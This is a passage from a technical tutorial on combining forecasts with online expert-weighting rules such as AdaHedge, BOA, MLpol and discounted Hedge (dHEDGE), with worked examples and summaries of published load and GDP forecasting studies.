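where the gap in each step is the combination's loss minus the mix loss. Raising η lowers the first term but tends to raise the second. The tuned constant rate assumes the largest gap that is possible in every step, η/8. AdaHedge measures the actual gaps and sets

η = (ln K) / (total gap so far).

The rate starts at infinity, as in follow-the-leader, and falls as the gaps accumulate. Applied to the losses of experts A, B and C from the worked example in the previous section, AdaHedge gives these figures:

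| Step | η | Weight of A | Combination's loss | Mix loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 0.680 | 0.291 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 0.806 | 0.334 | 0.326 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 0.865 | 0.239 | 0.225 | 0.015 |

The total loss is 1.40, compared with 1.71 for Hedge with β = 0.5 and 1.23 for follow-the-leader. A is clearly ahead and soon has most of the weight, so the gaps stay small and the rate barely falls.

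De Rooij and colleagues prove that AdaHedge's regret is at most twice the total gap. They also give a bound that depends on the best expert's total loss L*:

regret ≤ 2√(L*(T − L*) ln K / T) + (16/3) ln K + 2.

For the town over 720 hours, where the day model loses 180, this bound is 32, which is worse than the bound of 20 for the tuned constant rate. If the best model lost only 0.01 per hour, this bound would be about 13.

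AdaHedge's weights also don't depend on the units of the losses. If every loss is 10,000 times larger, the gaps are too, η is 10,000 times smaller, and the weights don't change. A forecaster doesn't need to know the largest possible loss in advance. However, a single huge loss still affects both the expert's total and the gap.

AdaHedge can perform poorly on some easy data. A few difficult steps early on enlarge the total gap, which lowers the rate and makes the weights more equal. More equal weights then produce larger gaps, and the rate falls further. De Rooij and colleagues show this with two experts, one of which takes a small early lead and keeps it while the two alternate between losses of 0 and 1. After 1,000 steps, follow-the-leader had a regret of 0.5, while AdaHedge's regret was close to its worst case. Their FlipFlop algorithm switches between the two rules according to the gaps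 each has accumulated. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow-the-leader plus 4.64, and it keeps a worst-case bound of the same form as AdaHedge's, with larger constants.

### A fast constant rate for squared error

Squared error has a much better guarantee if the forecasts and outcomes stay within a known range. Suppose they all lie between 0 and 1. For any outcome y, the function e^(−η(x − y)²) is concave in the forecast x as long as 2η(x − y)² ≤ 1 throughout the range. Since x and y are never more than 1 apart, η = 1/2 is small enough.

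The value of such a curve at an average is at least the average of its values. Therefore

e^(−η × loss of the averaged forecast) ≥ sum of weight × e^(−η × loss),

and taking logarithms shows that the averaged forecast's loss is no higher than the mix loss. The gap drops out of the regret bound, leaving only (ln K)/η. With three experts and η = 1/2, the total regret is at most 2.2, whether the series lasts a day or a century. The tuned constant rate allows 20 over 720 hours and 69 over a year.

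This does not contradict the coin-tossing argument that no rule can do much better than √(T ln K / 2), because that argument concerns the weighted average of the experts' losses. Here the forecaster averages the forecasts themselves, so it benefits when their errors cancel. The guarantee does not hold if the forecaster picks a single expert, or if the loss is absolute error, which lacks the necessary curvature.

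In real units, a range of width R requires η = 1/(2R²), and the total regret is at most 2R² ln K. If the town's demand and all the forecasts stay between 400 and 800 MW, this bound is about 352,000 MW², or 40 MW² per hour over a year. If the best model has a root mean square error of 30 MW over the year, the combination's error is at most 30.7 MW. Over 30 days, with the same error for the best model, the limit is 37.3 MW. The regret bound is proportional to R², so extending the range down to 200 MW makes it 2.25 times as large.

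### BOA and MLpol

Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA) is designed to learn similarly fast under weaker conditions on the loss. In *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, Wintenberger (2014) added a correction to the exponential weights that depends on how much an expert's results vary. Let r be the combination's loss minus the expert's loss in a step, so that r is positive when the expert did better. Up to a constant factor, BOA bases the weight on the sum of r − ηr², whereas Hedge in effect uses the sum of r alone.

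Suppose one expert beats the combination by 0.1 at every step, while another alternately beats it by 0.6 and loses to it by 0.4. Both are ahead by 0.1 on average, so Hedge gives them equal weights after any even number of steps. With η = 0.5, BOA credits the steady expert with 0.095 per step and the erratic one with an average of −0.03.

The fully adaptive version of BOA gives each expert its own learning rate and adjusts it using estimates of the range and variance of r (Berrisch and Ziel, *CRPS Learning*, 2021). The forecaster has no rate to choose, so *Stochastic Online Convex Optimization. Application to probabilistic time series forecasting* (2021) describes BOA as parameter-free. For squared error and independent, bounded data, Wintenberger proves that the excess error after n steps shrinks in proportion to (ln K)/n with high probability. Ordinary exponential weights can't achieve this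 with high probability. Adapting the rates introduces only an extra factor of log log n, which grows very slowly.

MLpol, a rule in the opera package, does not use the exponential function. It adds up r for each expert, sets negative totals to zero and multiplies each total by a rate of 1/(1 + the sum of r²). Suppose three experts have totals of 3, 1 and −2, and sums of squares of 5, 1 and 4. The products are 3/6, 1/2 and 0, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first expert is further ahead than the second, but its r has been more erratic, which lowers its rate enough to make their weights equal. Unlike Hedge, MLpol can reduce an expert's weight to zero and later restore it.

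BOA had an early practical success in a 2021 competition to forecast a city's hourly electricity demand after the COVID-19 lockdowns. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition* (Ziel, 2022) describes the entry that came third, though the top three were not significantly different from one another. The entry combined a handful of models chosen on recent data, using separate weights for each hour of the day and smoothing them across neighbouring hours. The competition scored forecasts by absolute error, for which the fast constant rate has no guarantee. Over the 30 test days, the entry's mean absolute error was 23.4% lower than the organisers' benchmark. This included a further 4% gain over the best single model, compared with about 10% on the validation data. Ziel did not compare BOA with plain Hedge on the test, so the result is stronger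 evidence for combining the models than for using BOA to do it.

### A comparison on United States GDP growth

Ballarin and colleagues compared several of these rules directly. Their experts are echo state networks, neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training only fits a linear output. Because the connections are random, the networks can differ widely in accuracy, which makes them natural candidates for combination. The researchers built 16 pools of 1,000 networks each, using four designs and four ways of varying the settings. They trained the networks on data up to 2007 and forecast growth one quarter ahead for the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019.

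The table gives the mean squared error relative to always forecasting the average growth of the training years, so lower is better. A simple autoregression scored 0.758.

| Rule | Average over the 16 pools | Best pool | Worst pool | Pools in which the rule won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHedge | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.711 | 8 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.625 | 0.465 | 0.907 | 8 |
| Hedge, decreasing rate | 0.668 | 0.558 | 0.846 | 0 |
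| Hedge, constant rate | 0.683 | 0.588 | 0.839 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.918 | 0 |

AdaHedge and follow-the-leader won equally often, but AdaHedge's average error was 8% lower because it did not do very badly in any pool. Follow-the-leader did best when the networks differed only in their random connections. It did worst in two pools with widely varying penalty settings, where its errors were about 0.9 and AdaHedge's were about 0.6. But with 9 predictors instead of 33, follow-the-leader won 11 pools and AdaHedge won 5.

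The constant and decreasing rates may have done worse partly because of how they were set. Ballarin and colleagues fixed the constant rate at 10,000 and used the same number to scale the decreasing rate, without tuning either on the test quarters. Follow-the-leader, which is Hedge with an infinite rate, beat the constant rate in 12 of the 16 pools, so a higher constant rate might well have done better. The comparison is good evidence for a rule that sets its own rate, but weaker evidence that such a rule would beat a well-chosen constant rate.

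Capping the losses at the 99th percentile changed the errors of the two winning rules by no more than about 6%, and follow-the-leader's error was unchanged in 11 pools. The errors of the constant and decreasing rates rose by 1% to 9%. The researchers had adjusted those two rates for the new scale of the losses, so the increase came from the cap itself. With a cap at the 95th percentile, follow-the-leader's error fell by 26% in one pool and rose by 23% in another.

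All these figures come from a single series of 48 quarters that begins with a financial crisis. Ballarin and colleagues redrew each pool of networks 100 times to check how much the results depended on the particular networks, and compared the rules with the single network that looked best on data from before the test. Depending on the pool, follow-the-leader beat that network in 61% to 95% of the draws, and AdaHedge did so in 50% to 100%. Every draw was tested on the same 48 quarters, so the check can't show whether the same rules would win in another period.

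## Setting the starting weights from validation data

With equal starting weights, a poor expert has as much influence on the first forecasts as a good one. The learning factor β determines how quickly this changes, but even a well-chosen β has no effect until the experts have incurred some losses.

Suppose the best of three experts loses 0.1 less per hour than each of the other two, and β = 0.9. Starting from equal weights, Hedge loses about 1.5 more than the best expert over the first 24 hours, 7.7 more over the first week and 10.5 more over the first 30 days. By then the best expert has almost all the weight, and the extra loss stops growing. Over a year, it is 0.001 per hour. In a one-day test it is 0.064 per hour, only slightly less than the 0.067 of a plain average, so a test this short mostly measures the effect of the equal starting weights.

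Freund and Schapire describe the starting weights, which must sum to one, as a "prior" over the experts and advise giving the most weight to the experts that seem most likely to do well. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives the same advice and uses equal weights as the default when nothing is known about the experts.

### The guarantee with unequal starting weights

The proof of the Hedge guarantee needs only a small change. If an expert starts with weight w and has a total loss of L_i, its final weight is w × β^L_i, and the sum of the weights cannot fall below that. The sum now starts at 1 instead of K, so the ceiling is e^(−(1−β)L). Comparing the two gives Freund and Schapire's general bound:

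L ≤ (ln(1/β) · L_i + ln(1/w)) / (1 − β).

The bound is the same as the earlier one, except that ln(1/w) replaces ln K. With Hoeffding's inequality, the regret against the expert is at most ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8, so the starting weights affect only the first term. For squared error with a suitable constant rate, the second term disappears, and the bound is ln(1/w)/η (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017, *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*).

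The table applies this to the example above, with the two worse experts sharing the rest of the starting weight equally.

| Starting weight of the best expert | ln(1/w) | Extra loss, 24 hours | Extra loss, one week | Extra loss, 30 days | Bound, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 36.9 | 47 |

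Good starting weights can lower the regret bound by at most the 10.5 that comes from equal weights, but bad ones can raise it without limit. Compared with equal weights, starting weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 reduce ln(1/w) by 0.88 if the favoured expert turns out best and raise it by 1.20 if another expert does. By this measure, they are worth using only if the favoured expert has at least a 58% chance of being the best.

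In the four-step example with experts A, B and C and β = 0.5, giving A a starting weight of 0.8 would have cut the combination's total loss from 1.71 to 1.11. A starting weight of 0.02 would have raised the loss to 2.23, more than the 1.83 from keeping the weights equal throughout.

Freund and Schapire also prove a version of the bound for groups of experts, which uses the group's combined starting weight and the largest total loss of any member. This version matters when a pool contains near-copies. If ten of eleven experts are versions of the same neural network and the eleventh is a regression, equal weights give the networks ten elevenths of the total, and ln(1/w) for the regression is 2.40. Giving half the weight to the regression and a twentieth to each network makes ln(1/w) 0.69 for both the regression and the networks as a group.

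AdaHedge, which sets its own learning rate, can also start from unequal weights. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) contains a bound for this case, in which the regret against an expert is at most

1.12 × (1 + ln(1/w)) × √(sum of squared spreads),

where the spread is the difference between the largest and smallest loss in a step. The factor in front of the square root is 1.4 for a starting weight of 0.8, 2.3 for one third and 5.5 for 0.02.

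### Recipes

The simplest method is to make each starting weight inversely proportional to the expert's validation error, as in the classical combinations of Bates and Granger. Another is to run the Hedge update over the validation data. This makes an expert's starting weight proportional to β^(validation loss), so a forecaster can calculate it directly from the total loss.

The two recipes can give very different weights. Suppose that the town's day, night and backup models lose 6.0, 7.2 and 9.0 in every 24 hours of validation, and that β = 0.9:

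| Validation period | Inverse error: day, night, backup | Replay: day, night, backup |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 |
| 720 hours | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00007 |

Inverse-error weights depend only on each model's average loss, so a month of validation data counts no more than a day. Replay treats the validation period as an earlier part of the run, so a small hourly lead adds up until one model has nearly all the weight. To get starting weights between these two, a forecaster can multiply each model's average validation loss by a chosen number of hours. Counting the 720 validation hours as one week gives starting weights of 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07.

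Kim and colleagues tested inverse-error weights throughout a run instead of only at its start. The weights stayed close to equal except in a few cases where one expert was clearly better. Inverse-error weighting reduced the mean squared error by 2.3% on average, compared with 4.0% for Hedge starting from replayed weights. This supports replay over inverse errors, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the later updates.

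A forecaster may also favour a model for reasons other than validation data. For example, a grid operator may already rely on the model and mainly want to avoid doing worse. If the existing model starts at 0.9 and two new ones at 0.05 each, with β = 0.9, the first term of the bound falls from 10.4 to 1.0 against the existing model and rises to 28.4 against either new one. Kim and colleagues mention stricter rules, by Even-Dar and colleagues (2008) and Sani and colleagues (2014), that keep the regret against one chosen benchmark constant while still competing with the best expert.

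However the starting weights are chosen, none should be zero, because Hedge only multiplies weights and an expert that starts at zero stays there. A very small weight is almost as bad. The backup model's weight of 0.00007 makes ln(1/w) equal to 9.5, so the first term of the bound would be 90 if that model became the best. A forecaster can set a floor by multiplying all the starting weights by 0.94 and adding 0.02 to each. This reduces the backup model's term from 90 to 37 and raises no other expert's term by more than 0.6.

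### How discounting erases the start

All this assumes that the starting weights go on counting, as they do in plain Hedge. In dHEDGE, the discounted version, the forecaster raises each weight to the power γ before multiplying it by β^loss. On a logarithmic scale, one step is

ln(new weight) = γ × ln(old weight) − η × loss,

and after n steps

ln(weight) = γ^n × ln(starting weight) − η × (discounted sum of the losses).

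The influence of the starting weights is therefore multiplied by γ at every step. With γ = 0.95 it halves in about 14 steps, and with γ = 0.99 in about 69. With γ = 0.1, only 1% of it is left after two steps.

Suppose one expert starts at 0.8 and another at 0.1, and that their losses are equal from then on. The first weight is initially eight times the second, and the ratio then falls as follows:

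| γ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 14 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Hedge) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Discounting greatly reduces the harm from bad starting weights, but it also reduces the benefit of good ones. With γ = 0.95 and hourly data, careful starting weights help for a day or two, which can still matter if the test is that short.

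If the forecaster runs the discounted update over the validation data, older losses within those data fade too. With γ = 0.95, a loss from three days earlier counts 2.5% as much as the latest one, so a month of hourly validation data gives practically the same starting weights as its last three days.

Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *An aggregating strategy for shifting experts in discrete sequence prediction*, introduced dHEDGE with equal starting weights. They wanted neither the experts nor the combination to need training beforehand, and acknowledged that this would mean larger losses at the beginning.

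### When the validation data mislead

The worst mistake is to set the weights on data that some of the experts have already trained on. Suppose one model has memorised its training data and loses 0.05 per hour there but 0.35 on new data, while a second model loses 0.25 on both. Running Hedge on one week of the training data with β = 0.9 gives the first model 97% of the weight. On new data the second model loses 0.1 less per hour, so its weight takes two weeks to catch up. In total, plain Hedge loses about 34 more on new data than the second model alone, compared with 7 more if the weights start equal.

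Validation data can come from a different regime than the one being forecast, even if it was held out from training. A model that does best in a mild summer may do worst in winter, and validating on more summer data only makes the starting weights more extreme and slower to correct. A forecaster with data from several seasons can check whether the same model does best in each. If not, starting weights closer to equal are safer. A forecaster who knows which season is coming can instead use separate starting weights for each season.

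A short validation window causes further problems when it is used to set the starting weights, β and γ together. Davis, Raina and Jagannathan (2019), in *Grids versus Graphs*, used validation data to set all three for combining taxi forecasts. In their earlier *Taxi demand forecasting* (2018), they chose β and γ on a single 24-hour window.

If one model leads throughout such a window, a search over β will usually favour a small value, and the replay then applies that β to the same lead, in effect using the same evidence twice. Suppose that after 24 hours the model is 1.2 points ahead of one rival and 3.0 ahead of another. Its starting weight is 0.38 with β = 0.9, but 0.94 with β = 0.1. It is better to choose β and γ on several earlier windows and keep the latest one for the starting weights. With only a day or two of data, this isn't possible, and a default β with nearly equal weights is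 probably the better choice. Under strong discounting, a badly chosen β or γ does more lasting damage than bad starting weights, because it affects every later step.

### A warm start on held-out data

Kim and colleagues avoid this double use by using part of the held-out data only to set the starting weights. Their experts are an unchanged base model and two corrected versions of it. A static corrector learns its adjustment once, from the base model's training data, while an online corrector keeps learning from new errors.

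Each forecast covers the next H steps (96 in the main tests), and the researchers score it only when all H outcomes are known. The weights therefore can't change during the first H forecasts, so their starting values matter more than in ordinary Hedge.

The held-out data come after the training period and before the test. Kim and colleagues divide them into three consecutive parts, shown here for a benchmark of daily exchange rates:

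| Part of the held-out data | Purpose | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting region | First training of the online corrector | 303 |
| Warm slice | Starting weights | 296 |
| Last tenth | Deciding when to stop training the correctors | 66 |

The warm slice always contains H + 200 forecasts, so about 200 losses become available within it. The replay works as follows:

1. Begin the slice with equal weights.
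2. Go through it in order, with the same learning rate (η = 0.1), the same scaling of the losses and the same delay as in the test.
3. Use the final weights for the first test forecast.

Kim and colleagues compared the warm start with equal starting weights on the exchange rates, with the neural network PatchTST as the base model and the online corrector as the only other expert. The corrector alone had a mean squared error 65% higher than the base model's. From an equal start, it kept half the weight for the first 96 forecasts and lost it all between the 144th and 156th. Over the whole test of about 1,500 forecasts, the combination's error was still 5.8% higher than the base model's. With the warm start, the corrector had almost no weight from the beginning, and the combination's error matched the base model's.

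This case favours a warm start because one of the only two experts was very bad and was already bad in the validation data. The gain would be smaller with experts of similar quality. The length of the slice mattered little in another test, which used the combination of data set and base model where the full three-expert combination had done worst. The error was 0.15% above the base model's with both the usual slice and a slice of H + 400 forecasts, and 0.08% below it with a slice of H + 100.

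The warm start failed when the online corrector had too little data to learn from. On the same exchange rates, but with a linear base model and forecasts 192 steps ahead, only 120 forecasts remained for the fitting region. The corrector happened to do well on the warm slice, so it received more than 96% of the starting weight in four of five runs, but it did badly in the test. On average, the combination's error was 23% higher than the base model's. In the fifth run, where the corrector did not get most of the weight, the combination was no worse than the base model.

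Hedge removed the corrector's weight within the first quarter of the test, but in the run the researchers traced, most of the damage came from the first 192 forecasts, before any loss was available. Setting a small minimum for the other weights would have helped little. A cap on the largest starting weight would have limited the damage, but it would also have made the start worse whenever the model it limited was the best.

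Adding a fourth expert caused a similar problem with Danish electricity demand, even though this expert needs no fitting. It shifts the grid operator's published forecast by the average of that forecast's recent errors. It did well on the validation slice and started with 60% of the weight, but in the test its error was 23% higher than the operator's. Its weight soon fell and averaged 0.4% over the test, yet the combination's error was 5.0% higher than the operator's, whereas without the fourth expert it had been 0.5% lower.

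A weekly series of influenza-like illness was too short for the full validation slice, so Kim and colleagues tried slices of 33 to 77 forecasts. In five set-ups, the warm start was never better than equal weights. Both starts improved on the base model, but equal weights improved on it by up to 1.75 percentage points more. Kim and colleagues had scored the online corrector on the short slice before the corrector had adapted to the series, but it later received most of the weight in the test.

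## Discounting old losses: the dHEDGE update

Plain Hedge adapts slowly when the best expert changes because it weights old losses as heavily as recent ones. For this reason, *Leveraging online learning for CSS in frugal IoT network* (2019), a study of radio devices that detect whether a channel is occupied, uses dHEDGE, which gives each loss less weight as it ages.

### The update

The update from the previous section, with γ as the discounting factor, is

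new weight = (old weight)^γ × β^loss.

Raj and Kalyani gave the rule its name, but the recursion is older. Freund and Hsu (2008) describe it as a "dampening" of the previous weights in *A new Hedging algorithm and its application to inferring latent random variables*, and it also appears in Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*.

To see what the power does, start an expert at a weight of 1 and give it the losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃. Its weight is then

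- β^ℓ₁ after the first step,
- (β^ℓ₁)^γ × β^ℓ₂ = β^(γℓ₁ + ℓ₂) after the second,
- β^(γ²ℓ₁ + γℓ₂ + ℓ₃) after the third.

Each further step multiplies all the earlier losses in the exponent by γ once more. After N steps the weight is therefore β^D, where

D = sum over n from 1 to N of γ^(N−n) × ℓₙ.

The discounted loss D replaces the total loss that plain Hedge uses. A forecaster still needs to store only one number per expert, because the new D is γ times the old D plus the latest loss.

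With discounting, the order of the losses matters. In the earlier four-step example, expert A had losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 0.95, its discounted loss is 0.837. If the 0.3 had come first, the discounted loss would be 0.828, because the 0.3 would have been discounted three times instead of once.

dHEDGE raises the old weights to the power γ, which shrinks the logarithm of their ratio, where Hedge stores past losses. With γ = 0.95, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.809 and 0.217, and their ratio falls from 4 to 3.7. Multiplying the weights by γ instead would have no effect, because they would become 0.76 and 0.19, which have the same ratio as before, and normalising would restore 0.8 and 0.2.

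The discount factors 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective memory. For γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps. This is a rough guide, since older losses still count. The latest 20 losses have 64% of the total influence, and the latest 60 have 95%.

### A second flattening in the original algorithm

Raj and Kalyani use w^γ in the update and also normalise w^γ, instead of w, to get the forecast weights. The forecast weights are therefore slightly more equal than the stored ones.

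With equal starting weights, this second use of the power is equivalent to choosing a different β. Since w = β^D, w^γ is (β^γ)^D, so a simpler algorithm with a learning factor of β^γ gives the same forecast. For β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, that factor is 0.518, a barely noticeable change. For γ = 0.1 it is 0.933, which makes the weights nearly equal.

Later users have dropped the step. In *Taxi demand forecasting*, Davis and colleagues pick the expert with the largest w, and the omission doesn't affect their choice because raising positive weights to a power never changes their order. It does matter when someone mixes the forecasts using a β copied from a paper that used the other version. The examples below use w itself.

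### One switch, step by step

Suppose expert A loses 0.2 per step and expert B loses 0.4 per step for 100 steps, and then they swap loss rates. Let β = 0.5. After the first 100 steps, B's total loss is 20 higher than A's, so plain Hedge gives B about a millionth of the weight. The difference then shrinks by 0.2 per step, so the experts have equal weight again after another 100 steps.

In dHEDGE with γ = 0.95, the difference in discounted loss stops growing near 0.2/(1−0.95) = 4, where old losses fade as fast as new ones arrive. The difference is 3.98 when the experts swap. After that, A's old lead fades by 5% per step while B gains 0.2 per step.

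| Steps after the swap | A's lead, plain Hedge | B's weight, plain Hedge | A's lead, dHEDGE | B's weight, dHEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.000001 | 3.98 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.000002 | 2.17 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.000004 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 17.2 | 0.000007 | −0.11 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.00002 | −1.14 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.001 | −3.39 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | −3.95 | 0.94 |

B overtakes A at the 14th step. To find this number without a table, write the lead m steps after the swap as 4γ^m − 4(1 − γ^m), treating the old lead as exactly 4. It reaches zero when γ^m = 1/2, so

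m = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is close to ln 2 / (1−γ) when γ is close to 1.

For γ = 0.95 the two expressions give 13.5 and 13.9. Neither β nor the 0.2 appears in them, because β changes how far apart the weights are but not which is larger.

The formula has a 2 because B's advantage after the swap is as large as A's was before it. In general, the 2 becomes 1 + (old advantage per step)/(new advantage per step). If A had led by 0.6 per step and B now led by 0.2, dHEDGE would need 27 steps and plain Hedge 300.

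Over all 200 steps, a forecaster who switched experts at the right moment would lose 40. Plain Hedge loses 60.1, about the same as either expert alone, and dHEDGE loses 46.6. As in the earlier examples, these are weighted averages of the experts' losses. But in the first 100 steps, dHEDGE does slightly worse than plain Hedge, losing 22.3 against 21.1.

### What the shorter memory costs

That small disadvantage never goes away. As long as A stays 0.2 better per step, the lead in discounted loss can't exceed 4, so the ratio of the weights can't exceed β^(−4), or 16 to 1. In general the limit is

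β^(−gap/(1−γ)),

where the gap is the difference in loss per step. B therefore keeps 1/17 of the weight, about 6%, however long it has been the worse expert. This adds 0.012 to the loss at every step, or about 103 over a year of hourly forecasts. Plain Hedge would lose about 1 more than A in total, and then stop losing more.

The actual loss may be lower if the forecaster combines the forecasts, because some of the experts' errors may cancel. A forecaster who uses only the expert with the largest weight incurs no loss from the residual weight.

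The other drawback affects both mixing and picking. Real losses fluctuate, and a short memory averages over fewer of them. Suppose B's loss minus A's loss averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed. With γ = 0.95, A's lead averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1.3. B's weight is between 2.5% and 13% about two thirds of the time, although the experts haven't changed. With γ = 0.5, A's lead averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.46, so B is often ahead by chance.

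The table compares several discounting factors on this example, with β = 0.5. The recovery times leave out the fluctuations.

| γ | Effective memory | Recovery after a lead of 100 steps | Recovery after a lead of 10,000 steps | Residual weight of the worse expert | How often chance puts the worse expert ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 20% | 1.5% |
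| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | 69 | 0.0001% | almost never |
| 1 (plain Hedge) | unlimited | 100 | 10,000 | none | almost never, after a long run |

With γ = 0.99, recovery is faster after 100 steps than after 10,000 because the lead has not yet reached its limit at step 100. After 10,000 steps, this setting looks attractive because it cuts the recovery time from 10,000 steps to 69 while leaving the worse expert almost no weight, although 69 steps is nearly three days of hourly data and almost six years of monthly data.

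Wang and colleagues face the same trade-off when they fit combination weights by discounted least squares. They describe short memories as faster but noisier. For daily French electricity demand, they run fits with effective memories from 20 to 5,000 days side by side, because nobody knows the right length beforehand.

### Setting β and γ together

The limit on the weight ratio depends on both γ and β, so changing γ alone also changes the limit. Lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the recovery time, but it lowers the largest possible ratio from 16 to 4, which moves the combination towards a plain average.

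A smaller β can restore the ratio. Keeping it at 16 to 1 in the example requires a β of 0.87 for γ = 0.99, 0.5 for γ = 0.95, 0.25 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.5. Equivalently, the forecaster keeps η/(1−γ) constant, where η is the learning rate.

This does not make the weights steady again. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.001, one step in which A loses 1 and B loses 0 changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 1,000, compared with a factor of 2 when γ = 0.95 and β = 0.5. The two settings have the same limit, but the first often gives nearly all the weight to whichever expert did better in the last step or two.

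It therefore makes sense to choose γ first, based on how long the best expert usually stays best, and then β, based on how far apart the experts' losses usually are.

### When the best expert changes faster than the memory

A discounting factor can be short enough to make the weights move and still too long to be useful. In the town of the first section, the hourly losses by day and by night are 0.1 and 0.4 for the day model, and 0.5 and 0.1 for the night model. Suppose that the forecaster ignores the clock and picks the model with the largest dHEDGE weight. Once the pattern has settled, the results are:

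| γ | Hours per night on the wrong model | Hours per day on the wrong model | Loss over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 or 1 | 12 | 0 | 6.0 |

With γ = 0.95, the forecaster switches to the night model only for the last three hours of the night and keeps using it for the first three hours of the morning. This is worse than always using the day model. With γ = 0.99, the day model stays ahead throughout, so discounting doesn't change the picks. Only the shortest memory comes near the 2.4 of the best sequence, partly because the losses in this example have no noise.

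Sometimes a forecaster knows that something has changed but not which expert will benefit. Chernov and Zhdanov allow γ to differ from step to step, so that it can be 1 most of the time and much smaller at critical moments, which they call "mild restarts". If A led B by 20 when a lockdown began, one step with γ = 0.1 would cut the lead to 2, and B would need about 10 steps instead of 100 to catch up. A full restart with equal weights would remove the lead, but it would also discard everything known about models that had always been poor and would probably stay poor.

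### The same step in dynamic model averaging

In *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) derive the same update from different, statistical assumptions. They assume that one of K models generates the data at any moment and that this model occasionally changes. Each model's weight is the probability that it is currently generating the data.

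A full treatment would need the probability of moving from each model to every other, which for 17 models means a table of 289 numbers. Raftery and colleagues avoid this with a forgetting factor α slightly below 1. Each step then has two parts:

1. Before the outcome, raise each model's probability to the power α and normalise. This flattens the probabilities, since the right model may have changed. The flattened probabilities are the weights for the forecast.
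2. After the outcome, multiply each probability by the model's likelihood, meaning the probability density that the model had assigned to the outcome, and normalise again.

The first part of the update by Raftery and colleagues corresponds to w^γ in dHEDGE. Both methods forecast with the discounted weights, so Raj and Kalyani's algorithm follows the same order. The second part corresponds to multiplying by β^loss when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1/e. Raftery and colleagues derive the matching result for the weights, showing that the log ratio of two models' probabilities is a sum of past log-likelihood differences, each multiplied by α once for every step of its age.

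The likelihood also sets the scale of the losses, which a Hedge user has to choose separately. Suppose that all the models issue normal distributions with a standard deviation of 30 MW. The negative log-likelihood is then the squared error divided by 1,800 MW², plus a constant, so the learning rate for squared errors is 1/1,800. If one model is off by 50 MW and another by 10 MW, the first model's weight falls by a factor of 3.8 relative to the second's. This works well if 30 MW is about right, but the weights react too strongly if the true errors are usually twice as large.

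In *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, Bernaciak and Griffin (2022) treat dynamic model averaging as a softmax of discounted scores and allow scores other than the log-likelihood, such as one based on the returns of a currency portfolio. Apart from the choice of scale, this is the same update as dHEDGE. They also note that the weights become equal as α approaches 0. This happens because the update flattens the weights before the forecast. Without that flattening, the weights would depend only on the latest loss.

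Raftery and colleagues tested the method on a rolling mill, a machine that presses metal strip to a target thickness. The task was to predict the thickness of the strip just leaving the rollers, which the gauge measured only 24 samples later. With α = 0.99, the mean squared error from the 26th to the 200th sample was 76.1 for a combination of three models, 68.9 for a combination of 17, and 77.5 for the best single model. Over the remaining 18,858 samples, the combinations and the best single model were practically equal, at 20.6 to 20.7. The results changed little for forgetting factors between 0.97 and 0.995, or effective memories of 33 to 200 samples. But the researchers used the same factor for the coefficients inside each model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of discounting the weights.

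One of their simulations shows the fluctuation described above. The data came from one model for the first 12,000 samples and from another, with one more input, for the remaining 7,058. The correct model had the highest probability in 69% of the samples before the change and 65% after it. The wrong choices were mostly harmless, because several of the competing models contained the correct one as a special case.

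### Weights that reach zero

Raftery and colleagues raise each probability to the power α, then add a small constant c so that no model's weight becomes too small for the computer to store. Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019), in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, found that this constant can matter as much as the forgetting factor. They simulated 300 observations, 100 from each of three models in turn.

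| Constant c | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | With α = 0.99, the first model kept practically all the weight for the whole run. Even with α = 0.9, the weights never moved to the third model. |
| 10^−20 | The weights followed both changes for every α tested, but with α = 0.99 the first model's weight took about 50 steps to fall noticeably. |
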